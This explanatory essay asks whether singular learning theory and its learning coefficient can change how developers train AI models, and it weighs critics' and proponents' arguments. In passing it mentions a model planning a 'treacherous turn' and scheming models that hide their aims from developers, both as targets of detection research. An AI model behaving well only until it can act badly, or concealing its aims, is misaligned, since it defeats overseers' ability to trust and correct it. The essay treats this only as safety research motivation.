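# Can singular learning theory change how AI models are trained, or only describe it?

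## What singular learning theory measures in a neural network

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Several standard statistical theorems do not hold for such models. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory with students and collaborators over roughly the past two decades. Neural networks have this property to a high degree, and since about 2020 researchers, many of them at the University of Melbourne and the research organisation Timaeus, have used the theory to study how networks learn. Their main measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how tightly the data constrain a network's weights near a trained solution. Some of these researchers now want to use the theory to control what networks learn, but sceptics doubt that it will change what any developer does.

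### Loss, weights and singular models

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, an average penalty for bad predictions over the training examples. For a language model, the penalty on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the loss on a small random batch of examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss, and repeats. We can picture the loss as a landscape in which each point on the ground is one complete setting of the weights and the height is the loss there.

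Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and any small change in the parameters changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. The second condition technically means that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Ordinary linear regression is normally regular. A model that fails either condition is singular.

Different weights can give a neural network the same function. Many networks use units with the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs through and sets negative ones to zero. Doubling every weight going into such a unit and halving every weight coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, the mathematician Daniel Murfet grants that rescalings like this are "boring", because they exist everywhere in the weight space. The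 theory is useful for studying the freedom in the weights that differs from one solution to another. A network that has memorised its training set may need precise values for nearly all of its weights, while a network that has found a general rule may need them for only a few, even if both have the same loss.

### The local learning coefficient

To turn looseness into a number, start at a trained solution $w^*$ that sits at the bottom of a valley. Choose a small tolerance $\epsilon$ and collect all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the bottom. Write $V(\epsilon)$ for the volume of that set. As the tolerance shrinks the volume shrinks too, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient $\lambda$ by how fast:

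$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

Some valleys add a logarithmic factor, which rarely matters for what follows. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, and singling out a region $2^\lambda$ times smaller takes $\lambda$ more bits of information. So the coefficient is the number of extra bits about the weights needed to halve an already small error. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that a rough description of its weights is enough.

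$\lambda$ is easy to work out by hand in small cases. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the bottom of the valley is a quadratic bowl. The settings within the tolerance fill a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid whose width grows as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so its volume grows as $\epsilon^{d/2}$ and $\lambda = d/2$. With two parameters, the ellipsoid is an ellipse. Halving the tolerance halves its area, so specifying a setting inside it takes exactly one more bit. The steepness of the bowl affects only the constant $c$.

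*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss $(u+v)^2$, which also has two parameters. Any increase in $u$ cancels against an equal decrease in $v$, so the loss is zero along a whole line. The settings within the tolerance form a strip around that line. The strip's length stays fixed while its width shrinks as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which gives $\lambda = 1/2$. A regular model with two parameters would have $\lambda = 1$, but here the data constrain only the sum $u+v$.

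A third case is a single parameter $u$ whose loss rises as $u^4$. The loss stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $u$ lies within $\epsilon^{1/4}$ of zero, so $\lambda = 1/4$. The data determine $u$, but only weakly, because the loss near zero is flatter than any parabola. Measures of flatness based on curvature cannot distinguish this direction from one the network does not use, because the curvature at the minimum is zero in both. The quartic direction adds 1/4 to the learning coefficient, while the unused one adds 0.

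Real networks also have points where several valleys cross. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is zero on both axes and positive everywhere else. The set of perfect solutions is therefore a cross, which has no well-defined dimension at its centre. The coefficient there is 1/4. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to show that, under mild conditions, such points always have a well-defined exponent, however complicated the crossing.

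The coefficient measures simplicity for a given architecture, which may not match the everyday sense of simplicity. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends a trivial function with a random lookup table, weighting the function by $w^8$ and the table by $1-w^8$. The trivial function gets a coefficient of 1/2 and the table gets 1/16, so the table counts as simpler for this model. They regard the example as contrived and suspect that real networks behave better, but have no proof.

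In a singular model, the coefficient also depends on the data, and changing the mix of training examples can raise the coefficient of one solution without affecting another's. In a regular model it is $d/2$ for any data. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses this dependence to choose training data. Its method relies on susceptibilities, which are derived quantities that describe how such measurements respond to a change in the data.

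### Free energy and the choice between solutions

The coefficient matters because of a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, rather than choosing one, and updates it as examples arrive. After $n$ examples, this distribution is called the posterior, and its density at weights $w$ is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ times a prior density, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. Restricting the posterior to the neighbourhood of one trained solution gives the local posterior.

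How much of the total probability does a neighbourhood hold? The answer depends on how low its loss is and on how much room there is near the bottom. Weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing, because the exponential crushes them. Those within about $1/n$ contribute nearly in full, and by the volume law they occupy a volume of roughly $(1/n)^{\lambda}$. The neighbourhood's share is therefore proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}\,n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of that share is the free energy:

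$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

The formula uses natural logarithms and omits smaller terms. Solutions with lower free energy are more probable. The first term increases with a solution's error, and the second increases with its complexity.

The Bayesian information criterion from classical statistics has the same form, with $d/2$ in place of $\lambda$. It would almost always rule out a deep network, because $d$ is enormous. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, trace this conclusion to a mathematical error in the derivation, which assumes a regular model. With the correct coefficient, which can be far below $d/2$, a huge network can have a modest penalty. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive the same term from the theory of data compression. They consider a sender who transmits a dataset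 by first sending a model of it, to limited precision, and then the data encoded with that model. They prove that a code exists whose length exceeds the ideal by $\lambda \log n$ to leading order, so the complexity penalty is also the extra code length needed to describe the model.

Among solutions that fit equally well, the Bayesian learner therefore ends up with the one that has the lowest coefficient, which is called internal model selection. If two solutions, A and B, have equal loss, the first terms cancel, and the odds in favour of A are $n$ raised to the power $\lambda_B - \lambda_A$. If B's coefficient is higher by only 1/2, the posterior favours A by 100 to 1 at 10,000 examples.

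When the losses differ, which solution is favored depends on the amount of data, $n$, because the loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only in proportion to $\log n$. Suppose the more complex of two solutions has a loss lower by 0.001 and a coefficient higher by 10. The difference in loss then counts for $0.001\,n$ in its favor, and the difference in complexity counts for $10 \log n$ against it.

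| Examples ($n$) | Advantage in fit | Complexity handicap | Posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | simple solution |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | complex solution |

About 5,000 examples past the crossing point, the odds already favor the complex solution by about 100 to 1. The theory's practitioners call this kind of abrupt switch a phase transition, because a small increase in data moves nearly all the probability from one region of weight space to another.

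The formula is exact only in the limit of large $n$, and the terms it leaves out could make it inaccurate at realistic sizes. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked it in a network small enough to solve on paper. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them, so its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane. In one solution, five of the arrows form a regular pentagon and the sixth input goes unrepresented; in another, all six form a hexagon. The hexagon has lower loss, but it fixes three more numbers (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias), which raises the coefficient from 7 to 8.5. Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon near 600 examples. When they sampled from the actual posterior, with ten datasets at each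 size, they saw the switch between 600 and 700.

The Bayesian theory succeeds there, but developers train networks with SGD, which follows a single path through the weights. In the same toy model, Chen and colleagues never saw SGD jump from pentagon to hexagon, and they state that Bayesian and SGD transitions have no necessary relation. A high barrier between two solutions can stop SGD from crossing, even if the solution on the other side has higher posterior probability. Chen and colleagues conjecture only that the jumps that do occur in training have Bayesian counterparts. Wang and Murfet likewise call it a hypothesis rather than a theorem that SGD finds the solutions with higher posterior probability.

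The formula also doesn't track training time, because $n$ counts examples and not training steps. This matters for grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its fixed training set. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the coefficient to rank the memorising solution against the generalising one, and leave the question of when SGD moves between them to the dynamics of optimisation. That division seems right, and it means a developer can use the theory alone to rank the solutions but not to predict when SGD will move from one to the other.

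### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume $V(\epsilon)$ directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weight settings around the trained solution and record how much the loss rises on average. Ji and colleagues compare this to dropping marbles near the bottom of a valley and noting how high each comes to rest. The estimator is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\,\big], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

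where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a local posterior with two adjustments. The factor $\beta$ softens the penalty on loss so that the samples spread out, and an added term, with strength $\gamma$, penalises distance from $w^*$ and so keeps them nearby. The formula works because, where volume grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the average rise in loss under such a distribution is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. With a million examples $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 corresponds to a coefficient of about 72.

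The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. Each step moves the weights downhill on the loss of a random batch, pulls them back towards $w^*$, and adds random noise. Without the noise, the sampler would settle at a minimum and measure nothing. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, which makes the method practical for large networks.

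Checking the estimates is harder, because mathematicians know exact coefficients only for special families of models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) adds theoretical bounds that researchers can compare their estimates with, though only for networks with a single hidden layer. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, where the exact values are known, and it stayed accurate up to 100 million parameters. No exact values are known for language models, and there the sampler can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

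### Describing, predicting and intervening

The most modest use of a coefficient estimate is to describe a training run. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Most runs reached the same training loss, zero, but their coefficients differed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower coefficient and better accuracy on test images. The coefficient therefore gave information about the networks that training loss did not, but test accuracy ranked the runs in the same way and takes far less computation to measure.

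Prediction is harder, since the measurement has to come before the behaviour. The theory's one exact result here is Watanabe's proof that, under the theory's assumptions, the expected error of a Bayesian learner on new data is $\lambda/n$ to leading order. The result covers predictions averaged over the whole posterior, and as Murfet and colleagues point out, a single trained network generally does worse. There is little evidence from real training runs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge the evidence for the coefficient to be mostly retrospective, because researchers detect a transition after training and match it to an event they already know about. They report that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

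The question here is whether singular learning theory can lead developers to intervene in training. Intervening means stopping a run, inspecting a checkpoint, retraining, reweighting the data or withholding a model because of a measurement, when the developer would have done something else without it. A measurement can describe or predict well and still not lead to an intervention, because the developer might have made the same choice anyway or learned as much from an ordinary test. Developers can intervene without a complete theory of SGD. A data reweighting that reliably produces the intended change is useful even if the Bayesian argument behind it remains a hypothesis.

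## The doubt that a correct measurement would change any decision

*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) explains the theory through a conversation between Bob, who knows some of it, and Alice, who keeps asking what it is good for. Near the end, Alice imagines plotting the learning coefficient during a training run and noticing a change, "but what then?" Bob apologises and leaves. Several critics doubt that even a developer who knew the coefficient exactly would have a reason to act differently.

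Critics often raise four objections together, but answering one does not answer the others. One is that nobody has described a plausible use for the theory. Another is that plain experiments would answer the same questions. Some critics add that a developer cannot tell from one number which structure in a network changed, and others that the theory describes Bayesian posteriors, while developers train models by gradient descent.

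### The missing use case

A commenter under the dialogue, who said they had low confidence and little familiarity with the field, could not think of an application of the theory that was both plausible and considerably useful. The commenter agreed that understanding SGD better is probably good for safety, but thought the case for other lines of safety research was much stronger.

A mathematician involved in Timaeus's experiments replied that the case for the theory is the same as the case for Bayesian statistics. Developers train a model to low loss and may discard versions that score badly on a safety benchmark. Many settings of the weights pass both filters but can still behave differently on inputs that neither covered. Someone then has to work out which settings do what the developer intended. The learning coefficient is the obvious quantity to try, because it separates solutions of equal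 loss in the posterior. The commenter accepted much of this but still wondered whether it would lead to anything useful. The mathematician preferred to let later work settle the question and conceded that it had not yet done so.

Others in the thread gave different reasons to value the theory. One argued that very few approaches could support strong statements about a model before its training has finished, which would matter if the model were dangerous during testing or even during training. A developer could act on such a statement by halting the run early, but the participant did not say what value of the coefficient should prompt this. Another participant valued the theory for explaining rules of thumb, such as the observation that neural networks overfit far less than their parameter counts suggest. That is a reason to study the theory, but it does not change a developer's decisions.

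Proponents have since become more specific about their hopes. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland says he wants to learn when a benchmark will predict behaviour in deployment, and someday to detect that a model is planning a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires a scientific account of how data shapes a network's structure and how structure shapes generalisation. Timaeus, reviewing its work in 2024, reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. This removed its main worries about tractability, but it doesn't show that the techniques are useful.

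In a July 2024 dialogue, one defender of the theory agreed that it had not yet revealed anything deep about a real trained model that other methods could not have. The defender asked for patience and wrote that the complaint would be fair in two or three years, a period that is nearly over.

### The value of a measurement

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better someone can choose with a measurement than without it. We can use this definition to state the sceptics' doubt precisely. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

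Suppose a developer has a trained model and thinks there is a 10% chance that it generalises badly. Retraining costs 1 unit and certainly fixes the problem, while deploying a bad model costs 20 units. Deploying the model untested therefore has an expected cost of $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ units, twice the cost of retraining, so a developer with no further information should retrain.

Now suppose the developer has a test that raises an alarm for 60% of bad models and 20% of good ones. An alarm raises the probability that the model is bad from 10% to 25%, and no alarm lowers it to about 5.3%. But deploying costs less than retraining only when that probability is below 5%, because $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. The developer should retrain whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing even though it is informative. If it caught 80% of bad models instead, no alarm would lower the probability to 2.7%. The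 developer could then deploy every model that raised no alarm, and would save an average of 0.34 per model tested.

| Policy | Cost of retraining | Cost of bad deployments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deploy | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Always retrain | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Retrain after an alarm (60% detection) | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Retrain after an alarm (80% detection) | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

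With a 20% false alarm rate, the test becomes worth using once it detects just over 62% of bad models. That threshold depends on the stakes, because a measurement helps most when the decision is close. If the loss from a bad deployment were 10 instead of 20, the developer would start out undecided between deploying and retraining, and even the test with 60% detection would reduce the expected loss by 0.36.

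These rates measure how well a test separates good models from bad ones, not how accurately it estimates the learning coefficient. If many bad models have ordinary coefficients, a test that estimates the coefficient to ten decimal places could still catch only 60% of bad models. Better estimation alone therefore cannot answer the sceptics, who are in effect predicting that even the exact coefficient would not separate models well enough to meet the threshold. The commenter under the dialogue said that notably better predictions of how models behave after training, even if only in some cases, would change their mind.

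### Whether plain experiments would do

Bob cites three studies as evidence that the theory is useful. The first is the toy model of pentagons and hexagons by Chen and colleagues. In the second, researchers trained networks on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division) and found that those that had memorised the sums had very different coefficients from those that had learned the rule. In the third, researchers used the coefficient, along with other methods, to divide the training of a 3-million-parameter language model into stages.

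The commenter objected that researchers could have answered the questions in each case by experiment, and that none of the cases resembled one where they could not. A researcher can find out when a small language model acquires an ability by testing each checkpoint for it, and whether a network has memorised its sums by giving it sums it has not seen. New sums take almost no effort to produce, though Bob counts it as an advantage that the coefficient reveals something about generalisation without any new inputs.

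The mathematician answered that the choice of cases was deliberate. Researchers have to test a new measurement method where they can check its results by other means, and these experiments were meant to show that coefficient estimates work at scale and track something real. The commenter agreed that the experiments helped to show this, but maintained that whether the estimates were useful was a separate question. Both points hold, because success on known cases is necessary for trusting a method but does not establish that it will work where there is nothing to compare its results with.

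The thread did contain one possible example of something that plain experiments would miss. In 2023 the mathematician had used the free energy formula to predict that some training runs would contain stages in which the loss stays nearly flat while the coefficient falls. Researchers then found one such stage in small language models and two in transformers (the type of network behind language models) that they had trained on regression problems. A developer watching the loss would have seen little change. Other quantities, such as the size of certain normalisation weights, might have shown it, but a developer could track thousands of these and would have no reason in advance to pick the right one. In one of the regression stages, even standard measures of curvature seem not to have shown the change.

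This is good evidence that the coefficient can detect changes that don't show up in the loss. It is weaker evidence that the coefficient is useful, because the researchers only partly understood what had changed in those stages, and a developer who saw such a stage would have had no obvious way to respond.

The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a measurement can add to ordinary tests without being better than they are. In the invented example, suppose the developer's ordinary tests catch 80% of bad models and wrongly flag 20% of good ones. If the coefficient flags only models that those tests already flag, it adds nothing. But suppose it catches 60% of bad models and wrongly flags 20% of good ones, and its mistakes are independent of the ordinary tests' mistakes. A model that passes the ordinary tests but is flagged by the coefficient then has a 7.7% chance of being bad. That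 is above the 5% line, so the developer should retrain it, and the expected cost falls from 0.66 to about 0.58. The coefficient was worthless by itself, but it is now worth about 0.08 because it catches some bad models that the ordinary tests miss. Comparisons with cheaper methods should therefore count the bad models that only one method catches, as well as the total that each catches.

### One number for a whole network

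If one structure forms in a network and raises the coefficient by 5 while another simplifies and lowers it by 5, the total stays the same. A change in the total also doesn't show which structure caused it.

The commenter under the dialogue raised a version of this doubt about proposals to detect phase transitions. In the commenter's view, transitions are probably happening everywhere in a large network during the interesting part of training, and overall performance averages many S-shaped curves into something smoother. A developer would need to divide the network so that each transition falls within one part, and the commenter saw no reason to expect such a division to exist. The behaviours people care most about might be spread over a large fraction of the weights and arrive through a huge number of small changes. The commenter also thought the stages in the small language model had a simpler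 explanation: some abilities need several components, so they improve only once the other components are in place.

In reply, the mathematician pointed to restricted versions of the coefficient. Researchers can measure it for one part of a network by letting only that part's weights vary, or for one kind of data by computing the loss on that kind alone. They have applied both versions to the attention heads of a 3-million-parameter language model. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. The restricted coefficients tracked the heads as they took on different roles, and also reflected some heads' partial specialisation in computer code.

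Restricting the measurement to particular weights answers this doubt when the parts are known beforehand, as attention heads are. It helps less with a behaviour spread over many parts, because nobody knows which weights to choose.

The objection matters because an alarm helps only a developer who can act on it. The invented example assumed that retraining fixes a bad model. If retraining on the same data reproduces the failure, even a perfect test leaves the developer to choose between deploying a bad model and withholding it. Repairing the model would require knowing which structure is at fault and which data produced it. Even without that knowledge, researchers could use the coefficient to choose which checkpoints to examine more closely with other tools. The defender who had asked for patience found this more modest use more convincing, although the commenter doubted that the important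 behaviours would show up as distinct events even then.

### Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior

Three critics who have explained their doubts at length do not base their case on the common objection that the theorems concern Bayesian sampling and not SGD.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) rejects the objection that the theory describes Bayesian learning and not gradient descent, because the two behave similarly in experiments. Skalse doubts that a low learning coefficient explains good generalisation. Which functions count as simple depends on how an architecture turns weights into functions, and the theory's general theorems do not specify this. Skalse's example is a learner that fits polynomials with 15 parameters and, Skalse argues, prefers a complicated polynomial to a simple one that fits the data equally well.

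Murfet, replying under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, was unsure which function had the lower coefficient in that example but agreed that such learners can exist. (The lookup table that Lau and colleagues constructed is another case.) Murfet added that the theory comes close to explaining how a network with more parameters than the data seem to warrant can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on the data people care about. Skalse agreed that this stated the criticism exactly, and granted that in neural networks a low coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam suggested a table comparing what people want from the theory with what it currently covers.

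The correlation that Skalse grants gives developers a reason to try the coefficient as a signal. They would have to measure how strong the correlation is, because no theorem guarantees that the checkpoint with the lower coefficient is the one that will behave as intended.

One participant in that discussion did think that the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling matters more than many people realise. Networks that could learn the rule for modular addition sometimes memorise the sums instead, and the participant saw no way to explain this without the gap. Someone pointed out in reply that a Bayesian sampler would also memorise some of the time. The useful test is whether SGD does so at the predicted rate, which researchers can check on small networks.

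Ege Erdil, in *My impression of singular learning theory*, accepts the sampling picture and asks what the rest of the theory adds. Erdil treats SGD as a random walk that settles into a distribution over weights proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is the loss and $\beta$ depends on the learning rate. If $N(f)$ settings of the weights produce the function $f$, the walk ends at that function with probability proportional to

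$$N(f)\,e^{-\beta L(f)}$$

Functions that many parameter settings produce turn up more often, and they tend to be simple. This follows from counting, without algebraic geometry. The full theory adds that the most singular points dominate as the data grow without limit, but Erdil could not derive any new predictions about neural networks from this. Another commenter understood why broad valleys would attract SGD, but saw no mechanism that would draw it to the points where several valleys cross.

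One reply offered a small example in which the crossing matters. The function $\theta_1\theta_2 x$ is trained to output zero. Every point on either axis does this perfectly, so all of them compute the same function, but real training stops slightly short. If each weight is off by 0.01, a run heading for $(0, 1)$ stops at $(0.01, 1.01)$, where the product is about 0.01. A run heading for the crossing at $(0, 0)$ stops at $(0.01, 0.01)$, where the product is 0.0001. The remaining error is about a hundred times smaller, so it would help to know where the run is heading. But the example does not show that a developer needs the full theory, because Erdil's counting argument also favours the crossing once it includes nearby settings.

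Dmitry Vaintrob's criticism would apply even if developers did sample from the posterior. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that real networks are rarely in the regime the theory describes. The free energy formula holds when the data grow without bound while the number of parameters stays fixed. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to reach that regime is exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

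A very small change to the loss can also remove a singularity. For example, adding $10^{-6}(u-v)^2$ to the loss $(u+v)^2$ raises its coefficient from 1/2 to 1. But with far fewer than a million examples, the added curvature is too slight to detect, and the learner behaves as if the coefficient were still 1/2. The exact coefficient would then mislead a developer about how the model behaves, while an estimate made at the actual sample size could be informative.

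Vaintrob gives two cases in which predictions from singularities fail. For modular addition, a different theory, borrowed from statistical physics, correctly predicts the free energy, and no valley around a singularity controls it. The second case concerns the weight matrices of trained networks. Their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches inputs in different directions, shrink gradually, but singular learning theory's approximation requires a clear gap between large values and zeros.

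Yet Vaintrob admires much of the experimental work. The estimated coefficient, which physicists would call a heat capacity, can track how complicated a network's algorithm is whether or not singularities are responsible. On this view, the theory's mathematical correctness is "true but boring" for realistic models, and experiments must show that the measurements are useful.

The same dispute continued in a 2026 online discussion of deep learning theory. One participant argued that an ambitious theory should offer a clear new insight or be treated with scepticism until it produces interesting experimental results. This participant thought singular learning theory did offer such an insight, because older theories had failed to account for degeneracy in the loss landscape. Another replied that the supposed insights are much older and generally have nothing to do with singularities.

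Alice's last questions in *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* include a more practical worry, that the coefficient seems meaningful only at a local minimum, which large training runs presumably never reach. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory*, a blog post from December 2025, makes the same objection and suggests a repair. Random batches add noise to every step of SGD, with more noise at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes, and the optimiser cannot distinguish differences in loss smaller than this noise. Slightly different weights then become interchangeable in practice, much as exactly equivalent weights are in the theory. Similar arguments might therefore apply as soon as a run reaches its noise floor, well before any minimum. The post offers this as an intuition, without deriving it.

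These gaps matter less if a developer can check the coefficient against known outcomes. With models known to generalise well or badly, the developer can count detections and false alarms, and those counts are valid whether or not SGD samples from a posterior. Without such models, the developer has to rely on the theoretical argument that connects the coefficient to behaviour. The commenter under the dialogue expected this difficulty with scheming models, which hide their aims from their developers, because researchers have no real example whose internals they could test their methods on.

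## What proponents say developers will be able to do

Proponents of singular learning theory have published several roadmaps naming the decisions they want it to inform. In 2023 they wrote mainly about when to inspect or stop a training run. By 2025 they had turned to choosing training data.

### Roadmaps from 2023 to 2025

*Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) announced a research agenda of that name in July, aimed at building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), a fuller plan published the same month, proposed studying a network through the phase transitions of its training, much as biologists study an animal through the stages of its embryo's development. At the least, the plan was to tell evaluators and interpretability researchers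 when a network had changed and in which weights. Ideally, developers would be able to prevent a dangerous capability from forming, or stop the training run if they detected one.

They also listed four ways the plan could fail. Important structures might rarely form in transitions, or transitions might happen so often that nobody could sort through them. Each transition might involve most of the network. Or researchers might understand many transitions separately and still not understand the final model.

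Aborting a run also requires a timely warning. A commenter asked whether researchers could spot a transition before it happened. Murfet replied that transitions seem to show up in the learning coefficient earlier than in training or test performance, but did not know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

Hoogland and others founded Timaeus in October 2023 to pursue this agenda, with four people and a budget of about $145,000. They added a plan for evaluations based on understanding a model, which would help a developer decide whether to trust a good test score. Four months later, Timaeus reported finding hidden transitions in two small transformers. Some were slow when measured in training steps, so the group began to call them developmental stages. A slow change may still be worth inspecting, but it gives a developer no obvious moment to stop. Timaeus also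 expected its work to lead "eventually" to mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing that a model has produced an answer by an unusual internal route. That would help a developer decide, after training, whether to act on a particular output.

In an early 2025 review of the previous year, Timaeus gave dates for some of its plans. It was working on two projects with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and meant to finish both by April. In one, it was studying whether the theory could distinguish benchmark scores that a model gets by memorising from those it gets by generalising. In the other, it was studying how far a model can be compressed, which matters to developers guarding against theft because a smaller file is easier to smuggle out. Timaeus also wanted to predict how easily jailbreaks or malicious fine-tuning would defeat a model's safety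 training, and hoped to show concrete safety improvements on frontier models within 6 to 12 months. It expected to need two or more years to find better ways of choosing data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's preferences between responses.

That February, *You Are What You Eat* set out two goals, learning to "read" the structures inside a network and learning to "write" them by choosing the training data, which it called patterning. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Hoogland (2025) compared this with designing materials. Physicists can sometimes start from the optical or magnetic properties they want and work out a recipe for a material that has them. Hoogland hopes developers will one day start from the values and capabilities they want in a model and work out the training data needed to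 produce them. Proponents wrote in 2025 that such progress would not guarantee safety on its own.

### The argument from data to behaviour

The argument for patterning begins with how developers align models today. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token of internet text, and safety or instruction fine-tuning does the same with example conversations. Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker of mathematical answers teaches a model to reason, while reinforcement learning against human preferences teaches it to behave as people want. Hoogland points out that in each pair the method is nearly the same and the data differ. This is largely accurate, though reinforcement learning complicates it because a model's own actions help determine the data it learns from. *You Are What You Eat* treats this as a further challenge for the programme.

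Proponents next argue that data shape the loss landscape and so determine which solution training finds. The first part is true by definition, since the loss is an average over the data. For the second part, the free energy theorem describes which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers, but the claim that gradient descent prefers the same ones is a hypothesis. As evidence for it, *You Are What You Eat* cites an experiment in which researchers trained transformers on regression problems. The runs first approached a general rule and later moved to a memorised solution with a higher learning coefficient, which is the order the theorem predicts as the amount of data grows. However, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the agenda of Hoogland and colleagues, wrote that two key pieces were missing, an account of how Bayesian inference relates to gradient descent and an account of what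 sets neural networks apart from singular models in general.

If the hypothesis holds, even data that single out the intended behaviour may not be enough to produce it. In the earlier example of two solutions, suppose the simple one is a shortcut and the complex one is what the developer intended. If the intended solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a coefficient higher by 10, a Bayesian learner would prefer the shortcut until it had seen about 117,000 examples. If the developer added examples on which the shortcut fails, so that the difference in loss grew to 0.01 while the coefficients stayed the same, the learner would switch at about 9,100 examples. Proponents want to help developers choose which examples to add. A developer would have to know which ones widen the gap in loss, and would have to allow for the new data changing the coefficients too.

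The argument then depends on the geometry of the loss reflecting the structures inside the network. Hoogland calls this hypothesis structural Bayesianism and gives a simple example. If a ReLU unit never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's function, so the unused unit produces a flat direction in the loss landscape. A developer, however, needs to infer structure from geometry, and different structures could produce similar geometry.

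The attention-head measurements mentioned earlier provide some evidence that this can work in small models. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues published them in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025). In an interview with AXRP, Hoogland says the measurements suggested that information about common word sequences was moving from the first of the network's two layers to the second. The researchers then switched off individual heads and the connections between them, and found that the two layers worked together to match nested brackets and quotation marks. The coefficient helped the researchers decide where to look, but they needed ordinary interpretability methods to establish what they had found.

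Proponents also claim that internal structure determines behaviour on new inputs. This is trivially true of the full list of weights, which fixes a network's output for every possible input. The useful claim is that a much shorter description is enough to predict the behaviour that matters. Watanabe's theorem gives the expected error of a Bayesian learner from the learning coefficient and the number of examples, provided the learner has plenty of data and is tested on inputs like those in its training set. Susceptibilities give a first estimate of how behaviour will shift when the data changes slightly. For large changes, Hoogland only hopes that a few more terms of the same approximation will suffice, as they often do in physics.

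One reason for caution is that the theory itself predicts phase transitions, or sudden jumps from one solution to another, which an approximation built around one solution would miss. This step of the argument is weakest when deployment differs greatly from training, as it does in many of the failures that worry safety researchers.

The final step is to work backwards from the behaviour a developer wants to the data that would produce it. Hoogland suggests only that this may be partly possible. Wang and Murfet have since tried it in small networks, where they could check directly whether a change in the data had the intended effect.

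### Whether alignment needs this understanding

*You Are What You Eat* concludes that anyone who wants to solve alignment by shaping data needs a deep understanding of this chain. That does not follow from the fact that alignment works through data. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes, by sowing seed and keeping the best plants. Developers can likewise change a dataset, retrain, test the model and keep what works.

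The proponents' conclusion also depends on the claim that trial and error will miss the failures that matter most. *You Are What You Eat* supports this claim by noting that networks with equal training performance can behave differently outside training. It also cites research showing that people can easily undo current safety fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning makes only shallow changes. This argument is persuasive for a model that behaves well in every test a developer can run and badly afterwards, but much less so for failures that tests reveal, since developers can find and correct those without a theory.

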